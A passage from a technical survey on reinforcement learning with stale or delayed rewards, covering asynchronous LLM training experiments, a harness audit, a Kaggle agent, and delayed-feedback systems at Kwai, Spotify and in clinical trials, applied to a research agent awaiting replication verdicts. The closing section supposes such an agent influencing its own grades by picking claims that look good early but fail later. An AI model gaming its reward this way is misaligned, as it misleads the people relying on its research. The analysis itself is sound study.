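The experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, trained at lags of 1 and 8. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one importance weight for each whole answer. Routing replay makes the trainer use the same sub-networks that the writer used, which removes a mismatch that exists even when both have identical weights. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training on AIME 2024, a math competition exam used here as a test.

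| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3% | 30.2%, then collapse |
| GSPO | 32.3% | 31.5%, then collapse |
| GSPO with SAT | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| GSPO with SAT and routing replay | 35.8% | 34.8% |

The model tried each of the 30 problems eight times, so a percentage point is between two and three answers, and many of these differences could be chance. The collapses are less likely to be chance. They came after about 430 steps at lag 8, and only in the two methods without any extra correction. Both SAT and capped importance weights prevented them.

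The theory behind these limits does not guarantee improvement for long answers. The bound that Yang and colleagues start from subtracts a penalty from the expected improvement. The penalty is four times the largest possible reward, multiplied by the amount of probability the policy has moved between options, summed over all tokens. If the largest reward is 1, a shift of 0.1% at each of 1,000 tokens gives a penalty of 4, which is larger than any possible improvement.

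*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) proposes another correction, M2PO, which Li and colleagues tested against their own, PACE. M2PO leaves out the tokens with the most extreme importance weights until the average squared weight in the batch falls below a set level. On the six mathematics tests, it reached 38.8%, about halfway between unfiltered asynchronous and synchronous training. In a harder setting, where a smaller model could also run code, M2PO reached 39.1%, compared with 29.2% for unfiltered asynchronous training and 45.1% for synchronous training. PACE did better than M2PO in both settings, reaching 47.9% in the harder one.

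### Four faults in one comparison

The longest lags are in Pan's *Probe the Harness* (2026), which is mainly a warning about how such experiments go wrong. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school word problems and refreshed the writers' weights every 64 or 96 updates. A new method called SAN, which doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, at first appeared to beat both clipping and capped importance weights. Pan then read the scripts and logs line by line and found four faults:

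1. The trainer recomputed the "old" probabilities from its current weights. Every ratio was therefore exactly 1, and the clipping never took effect.
2. The setting that shuffles the problems never reached the runs with importance weights, so three runs that should have seen the problems in different orders all saw the same order.
3. In a second set-up, which replayed answers 32 updates old, the trainer used its first batch 33 times in a row.
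4. The code for two variants of SAN didn't match their written formulas.

With the first two faults corrected, SAN and importance weights did about equally well. At an interval of 96, the runs with importance weights ended at 76% to 79% accuracy, while the uncorrected runs ended at 10% to 28%. Just before the refresh, the uncorrected model had changed so much that a typical token from the old policy was at least 1,000 times less likely under the new one. At an interval of 64, the uncorrected runs still ended at 74% to 78%.

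In the replay set-up, the reward with importance weights fell to zero because of the third fault. It was 0.70 with a new batch at every update, but SAN was still 7 to 10 points more accurate.

The runs lasted only 100 updates, so at an interval of 96 almost all the training data came from the original weights. In a single run of 300 updates at an interval of 64, uncorrected accuracy peaked at 82% and then fell to 72%, which suggests that some of the shorter runs ended too early to show a similar drop.

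Two of these faults could easily recur in a research agent. Years after a claim, it is easier to recompute its probabilities from the current weights than to find the ones recorded at the time. And when the first few verdicts come in after a long wait, the agent's developers will be tempted to train on them repeatedly until more arrive. Pan recommends logging each importance weight against the probability that the writer recorded, and counting how many different batches the trainer has used.

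### Why the studies disagree

The table sets out what each study found for ordinary training, without any extra correction for stale data.

| Study | Model | Lag or refresh interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Lag of at most 1 or 3 | Slightly slower at 3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Lag of at most $k$, up to 8 | Slower, most of all at 8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Lag of 1 or 8 | Collapse at 8, after about 430 steps |
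| Song and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B | Refresh every 8, 16 or 32 updates | Collapse at high learning rates |
| Pan | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Refresh every 64 or 96 updates | Stable at 64 for 100 updates, collapse at 96 |

Song and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to the other models. Their Llama runs began to collapse when the interval times the learning rate reached about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Pan's runs at an interval of 64 had a product of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, some forty times higher, and did not collapse in 100 updates. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Song and colleagues' Qwen3-8B collapsed after 64 updates, but Yang and colleagues' runs lasted more than 400.

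Some of the disagreement comes from measuring lag in different units. One training step in DORA contains 16 updates of the weights, so a lag of three steps can mean 48 updates. Pan's training also included a penalty for moving away from the original model, which probably slowed the drift. The models, problems and batch sizes differ as well, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The studies agree more that the harm depends on how far the policy has moved since it wrote the answers, which the number of updates indicates only roughly.

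### An agent that learned to prefer quick programs

In the studies described so far, scoring an answer took almost no time. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained an agent whose rewards took varying amounts of time to arrive. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-3B, wrote programs for 12 data-science competitions from the website Kaggle. Its reward was a program's score on held-out test data, so the reward arrived only after the program had run.

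The agent's programs got faster as training went on. On a text classification task, the agent settled on logistic regression, which ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although a slower random forest scored 0.65.

They explain this by counting results. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the agent chooses program $x$, and $t_x$ the time the program takes to run. In a period $T$, they estimate, the trainer receives about $\pi(x)T/t_x$ results from $x$, so a ten-minute program influences training a tenth as much as a one-minute program that the agent chooses equally often. Their duration-aware correction multiplies each result by its running time, which cancels $t_x$:

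$$\frac{\pi(x)\,T}{t_x}\cdot t_x\,\hat{A}_x = \pi(x)\,T\,\hat{A}_x$$

where $\hat{A}_x$ is how much better than average the program scored. In practice they divide each running time by the average for the batch, to avoid very large updates. With the correction, the agent found slower and better methods, and in one example the score rose from 0.62 to 0.67. Over all the tasks, its best programs improved by 3.85% on average. Running times still fell during training, and the authors note that good programs tend to be fast anyway.

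The counting argument holds only if the agent divides its working time between programs in the proportions $\pi(x)$. If each processor instead picks a new program whenever it finishes the last one, slow and quick programs finish as often as the agent picks them, so the correction would favour the slow ones. The bias must then have another source, perhaps time limits that cut off slow programs, which the paper also mentions.

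A research agent that keeps making claims while it waits is in this second position. Suppose it makes the same number of claims each month in a quick direction, where verdicts take two months, and a slow one, where they take 12. After 24 months, it has verdicts on 22 months of quick claims and 12 months of slow ones. To balance the two directions, each slow verdict should count about 1.8 times as much as a quick one. Weighting by duration would make it count six times as much, which would be right only if each direction had its own laboratory running one replication at a time.

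### From 96 updates to 26,000

All these lags are much shorter than the wait for a replication. At an illustrative rate of one weight update every ten minutes, six months is about 26,000 updates, or 270 times Pan's longest refresh interval. The average wait in the cancer project, 197 weeks, would be about 200,000 updates. At Li and colleagues' 26 seconds per update for unfiltered asynchronous training, six months would be about 600,000 updates. Even Faraday, which trains on replication tasks, gets its grade after about 70 minutes, or seven updates at the illustrative rate.

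Song and colleagues' law can't be reliably extrapolated that far. For a refresh interval of 26,000 updates, the $1/S$ rule gives a largest stable learning rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, but the two other curves that fit their table, $S^{-0.6}$ and $S^{-1.3}$, give rates that differ by a factor of about 130. Their lag also returned to zero at every refresh, whereas an agent that waits six months for each replication result never gets a recent one. Pan's replay set-up had a constant lag, which is closer to replication, but the lag was only 32 updates.

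Pan's runs show that capped importance weights can keep a small model stable for 100 updates, but not that they can do so for 26,000. By then, the current policy might give almost no probability to the old policy's actions, in which case the old verdicts would hardly affect training.

The more basic difference is that replication delays the rewards as well as making the data old. In the asynchronous studies, a trainer can discard stale answers, have the current model write new ones, and score them within seconds. PACE works this way, and this is also why synchronous training is available as a comparison. A research agent can't do this because its new claims have no replication verdicts yet.

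Scores that arrive promptly also make a collapse visible quickly. At one update every ten minutes, Song and colleagues' models took between five hours and just over two days to collapse, and the scores of their latest answers showed the drop. A research agent could go wrong just as fast, but the replication results would not show it for six months. Song and colleagues looked for an earlier warning in the similarity between successive updates, but near the edge of stability this similarity did not rise until the reward was about to fall.

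The figure of 26,000 updates assumes that the agent's weights also train on something else, such as coding tasks with quick rewards. An agent that trained only on verdicts, once a month, would have a policy lag of six updates, well within the tested range. But Pan's trainer used 128 scored answers for each update, and DORA used 8,192 for each step. At 20 claims a month, the slow crop agent would need more than six months to collect 128 verdicts and 34 years to collect 8,192. If it trained on 20 at a time, each update would be much noisier than any in these experiments, which did not test whether a model can learn from so few rewards.

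## Systems in use that learn from late outcomes

Advertising companies and streaming services choose what to show next before they know how millions of their recent choices turned out. Doctors who run clinical trials have the same problem with far fewer people. Data from a few of these systems show how much late rewards hurt performance in practice, which was not measured in the theoretical work or the training experiments.

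### Advertising: when a missing sale counts as a failure

Advertisers call a purchase that follows a click on an ad a conversion. An advertising system estimates each ad's conversion rate to decide which ad to show and how much to bid. A click registers within seconds, but a purchase can take weeks. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) cites figures from the advertising company Criteo, where 35% of conversions came within an hour of the click and about 13% took more than two weeks.

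A system that counts every click without a purchase as a failure will underrate ads whose buyers take their time. If it waits a month for the final answer, it learns about last month's ads and shoppers. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, avoided both problems by fitting one model for the probability $p$ that a click ever leads to a purchase and another for the delay. If $F(e)$ is the share of purchases that arrive within time $e$ of the click, the chance that a click without a purchase will still lead to one is

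$$\frac{p\,(1-F(e))}{1-p\,F(e)}$$

With $p$ = 2% and Criteo's figures, the chance that a click with no purchase yet will still lead to one is 1.3% after an hour and about 0.3% after two weeks. The older click is therefore almost certainly a failure, while an hour without a purchase is only weak evidence of failure. Chapelle reported that the method worked on real traffic logs.

The 2017 paper used the same idea in a bandit. It divides the purchases so far by an adjusted number of clicks, in which each click counts only as much as the chance that its purchase would have arrived by now:

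$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{purchases so far}}{\sum_i F(e_i)}$$

Suppose an ad got 1,000 clicks more than a month ago and another 1,000 an hour ago, and 27 purchases have followed. The plain rate is 27/2,000, or 1.35%. The adjusted rate counts the recent clicks as 350, which gives 27/1,350, or 2%. The paper tested this adjustment in simulations, not in a live system.

The formula requires the delay distribution. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021), in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, found that this distribution differs between advertisers and can change over time. Many systems also set a cut-off and ignore later results. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, proved a regret bound for learners that do this while comparing pairs of options. The bound grows in proportion to the cut-off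 divided by the share of results that arrive before it, and the learner must know that share in advance.

### Hourly updates at Kwai

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe the system that now predicts purchases on Kwai, a video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou. A purchase counts if it follows the click within 30 days, but the system records the state of each click after one hour. The one-hour rate depends on both the 30-day rate and the speed of the buyers. An ad with a 2% rate whose buyers take under an hour half the time looks the same as an ad with a 4% rate whose buyers do so a quarter of the time, because both show 1%. TWICE therefore trains two models:

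1. One hour after each click, it trains the conversion model so that the predicted 30-day rate, multiplied by the share of purchases expected within an hour, fits what has happened so far.
2. Whenever a purchase arrives within the 30 days, it trains only the timing model.
3. Every hour, it updates both models and uses them to rank ads.

The timing model must account for changes in traffic. Suppose half of all buyers purchase on the day they click and the other half a week later. If today's clicks will lead to 1,000 purchases and last week's to only 100, then 500 quick purchases and 50 slow ones arrive today, and 91% of buyers appear to be quick. TWICE corrects this by comparing the purchases from each date's clicks with the number expected from those clicks. A research agent that makes claims at an increasing rate would face the same distortion, because most of the verdicts reaching it would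 be quick ones on recent claims, and the typical wait would look too short.

The offline tests replayed 174 million clicks from 60 days, 0.64% of which led to a purchase. Li and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a click that led to a purchase above one that did not.

| Training data | Kuaishou's own ads | Criteo's public data |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour records, no correction | 90.8% | 83.5% |
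| TWICE | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| Final 30-day outcomes, known in advance | 92.3% | 84.3% |

The gap between the first and last rows is the accuracy lost because outcomes arrive late. TWICE recovered 73% of this loss on Kuaishou's ads and 82% on Criteo's data. When late purchases also trained the conversion model directly, accuracy on Kuaishou's ads fell to 91.5%, probably because those purchases came from older clicks.

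In a live test on 10% of Kwai's traffic over eight days, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%. The system it replaced already corrected for late purchases, so these figures measure the gain from a better correction, not the full effect of delay. Li and colleagues could not compute the results until every click in the test was 30 days old.

### Podcasts and the 60-day wait at Spotify

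Some systems predict the late outcome from what people do early on. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, lists this approach alongside corrections for delayed conversions. Spotify uses it to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to for the 60 days after they discover them. For a new podcast, that outcome isn't known until two months have passed. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) first described the method in *Impatient Bandits*. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, added a regret bound and a live test.

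The model uses a daily record of whether each listener came back. From older podcasts with complete records, it learns how early listening relates to the 60-day total. A simplified version with a single early measurement predicts the total as

$$\hat r = \mu_r + \frac{c}{s^2 + v/n}\,(\bar y - \mu_y)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_y$ are the averages of the 60-day total and the early measurement across older podcasts, $c$ is their covariance, $s^2$ is the variance of early listening between podcasts, $v$ is its variance between listeners of one podcast, and $\bar y$ is the new podcast's average over $n$ listeners.

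Suppose people listen to a typical podcast on an average of two of its first ten days and three of its first 60, and that $c$ = 0.5, $s^2$ = 0.25 and $v$ = 4. People listen to a new podcast on an average of three of its first ten days. If that average comes from 16 listeners, the model predicts a 60-day total of 4 days. If it comes from 1,600 listeners, the model predicts almost 5, because the high early average is much less likely to be due to chance. Spotify's model applies the same calculation to all 60 days jointly and updates its prediction as each day's data arrive.

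Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 200 podcasts released in late 2021 and tested it on 200 from early 2022. The two sets together had 8.77 million listener records, with a median of 5,800 per podcast. Ten days of listening data were enough for fairly accurate predictions.

In a simulation, a recommender chose among 200 podcasts. The version that used daily listening did almost as well as one that saw every outcome immediately. A version that waited 60 days for each outcome lost much more reward in the first two months. Another version optimised whether people returned on the second day, and it lost reward throughout the simulation because second-day return was a poor guide to the 60-day total.

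Two further simulations are relevant to research agents. In one, only 60 podcasts were available at a time, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. Each podcast disappeared at about the time its first full outcomes arrived, and the version that waited for those outcomes did no better than the one that optimised second-day returns. The version that used daily listening had less than half the regret of either. In the other simulation, the daily-listening version had no information from older podcasts, and its regret was about the same as that of the version that waited.

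Spotify ran the live test for two months in its app, which had hundreds of millions of users. It assigned each user to one of two ways of ranking a shelf of podcasts they had never heard. Both multiplied the chance that the user would try a podcast by the number of days they were then expected to listen. To estimate those days, the control version learned only from people who had discovered the podcast at least 60 days earlier, and it gave newer podcasts a fixed default. The other version used the daily data.

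| Change compared with the version that waited | Recently released podcasts | All podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | +2% | no change |
| Discoveries per showing | nearly +30% | slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per showing | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per showing | over +50% | over +10% |

This test is the clearest live evidence that waiting causes a loss, because the two versions had the same goal and differed only in how they learned a podcast's long-term appeal. The size of the loss depends on the default the control used while it waited, and a default that varied with the podcast's subject might have narrowed the gap. Neither version recommended podcasts in order to learn about them, so the test supports the early predictions but not the bandit algorithm as a whole. Spotify later rolled the method out to all its users.

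### Clinical trials with patients still pending

In an adaptive clinical trial, doctors use the results so far to decide which treatment the next patient gets. Guha and colleagues trace the study of delayed results in such problems to work by Anderson in the mid-1960s. In *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, Berry first assumed that each patient's response is known before the next patient arrives, but called this assumption "seldom realistic".

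*The Two-Armed Bandit with Delayed Responses* (Eick, 1988) models a doctor who can give either a new treatment or an established one whose average survival time is known. If responses were immediate, a doctor who stopped using the new treatment would learn nothing more about it and have no reason to go back. With delayed responses, patients already on the new treatment continue to provide evidence after the doctor stops giving it to others. Suppose four of the first ten patients die within months and the doctor switches to the established treatment. If the other six are still alive two years later, the doctor may want to switch back.

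Eick's rule needs one extra number, the count of patients on the new treatment who are still alive. One count is enough because the model assumes that a patient's risk of dying in the next period doesn't depend on how long ago they were treated. Without that assumption, the rule may need to track when each pending patient was treated. Guha and colleagues show that the number of possible states then grows as $2^d$ for a delay of $d$ patients, which is about $10^{36}$ when $d = 120$.

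Hardwick, Oehmke and Stout, in *New adaptive designs for delayed response models*, compared three ways of allocating patients who arrive at random and respond after random times. One is a bandit rule that is optimal for their model, one is a new rule they call hyperopic, and the third is an older method called randomised play-the-winner. The older method can be pictured as an urn:

1. Start with one ball for each treatment.
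2. When a patient arrives, draw a ball, give that treatment, and return the ball.
3. When a response arrives, add a ball for the same treatment if it was a success, or for the other treatment if it was a failure.

While responses are pending, the urn doesn't change, and the trial goes on enrolling patients with the odds it already has.

A simple calculation gives the most that any such rule can gain. Suppose a trial enrols 240 patients over 24 months, and the treatments succeed in 70% and 50% of patients. An even split gives 144 successes on average, and giving everyone the better treatment would give 168. If responses take $L$ months, the trial has to assign the patients who arrive in that time without any results, so adaptation can add at most

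$$240 \times 0.1 \times \left(1 - \frac{L}{24}\right)$$

successes. That is 18 for a wait of six months, 12 for a year, and none for two years. The urn would gain much less. In the long run it gives the better treatment to 62.5% of patients, so with a six-month wait it would add at most about four or five successes. An uneven split can also make it harder to show that one treatment is better, so a small gain may not justify adapting.

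Adaptation can also mean stopping a trial early. In *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response*, Chick, Forster and Pertile (2016) worked out when to do this by weighing the benefit of choosing the right treatment against the cost of testing. The best policy is no trial, a trial of fixed size, or a trial that can stop at any point, depending on how promising the treatment looks beforehand and how long responses take. A long delay weakens the case for a trial that can stop at any point, because everyone may be enrolled before the first results arrive. They applied the model to data from published clinical trials.

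The evidence on trials comes from models and finished trials. None of these researchers ran the same live trial with both early and late responses, so they did not measure a loss from delay as directly as Spotify did.

### How these systems compare with replication

The table compares the three uses with replication. The advertising and recommendation figures come from Kwai and Spotify, and the replication figures come from the cancer project and SCORE.

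| | Lag | Number of outcomes | Share never seen | Can the party being rewarded influence the early signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Up to 30 days | About 1.1 million purchases in 60 days of data | None by definition, because no purchase within 30 days counts as a failure; purchases the system can't match to a click are missing | To some extent, because advertisers may control when and how they report purchases |
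| Recommendation | 60 days | 8.77 million listener records | Close to none, because the app records all listening | To some extent, because podcast makers can plan early episodes to bring listeners back |
| Clinical trials | Days to years, depending on the illness | Usually tens to thousands of patients | Patients who drop out; varies by trial | Possibly, if the people who assess patients know which treatment each one received |
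| Replication | 197 weeks on average in cancer biology; up to a year planned in SCORE's first phase | 50 completed experiments in the cancer project; 274 claims in SCORE | 74% of selected cancer experiments; 17% of SCORE papers started | Yes, if the signal is a grade for a paper that the agent wrote |

Over five years of operation, the wait for an outcome takes up less than 2% of the time available for learning at Kwai and about 3% at Spotify, compared with 75% for the average cancer replication.

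Kwai's method also depends on a large enough share of purchases arriving early. If 1% of replications finished within three months, each early success would have to represent 100 eventual ones, and a few lucky results could make a poor research direction look excellent. In the cancer project, even a replication that took the fast-quartile time in every phase would have needed 102 weeks.

Spotify's approach needs past cases in which both the early signal and the final outcome are known. A research agent has far fewer of these. If SCORE's 274 claims had all been graded and spread evenly across grades A to E, the replication rate for each grade would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. That would be precise enough to roughly separate good claims from bad ones, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring grades. The simulation without older podcasts suggests that an agent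 with no such history would gain little from early signals.

Missing outcomes are also easier to interpret in advertising. After 30 days without a purchase, the system can score the click as no sale, whereas an unfinished replication might have succeeded or failed if completed.

The early signals at Kwai and Spotify come mostly from shoppers and listeners, who have no stake in how the system scores an ad or a podcast. A grade for a research agent's paper, however, depends on text the agent wrote. The closest equivalent to Spotify's daily listening would be the independent laboratory's first measurements, such as how many plants are alive a month into the repeated trial. In the cancer project, laboratories started their experiments after about 61 weeks on average, so early measurements could have arrived in about a third of the time a verdict took. The agent couldn't write those measurements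 itself, but it could still choose claims that look good in the first month and fail by the end of the season.
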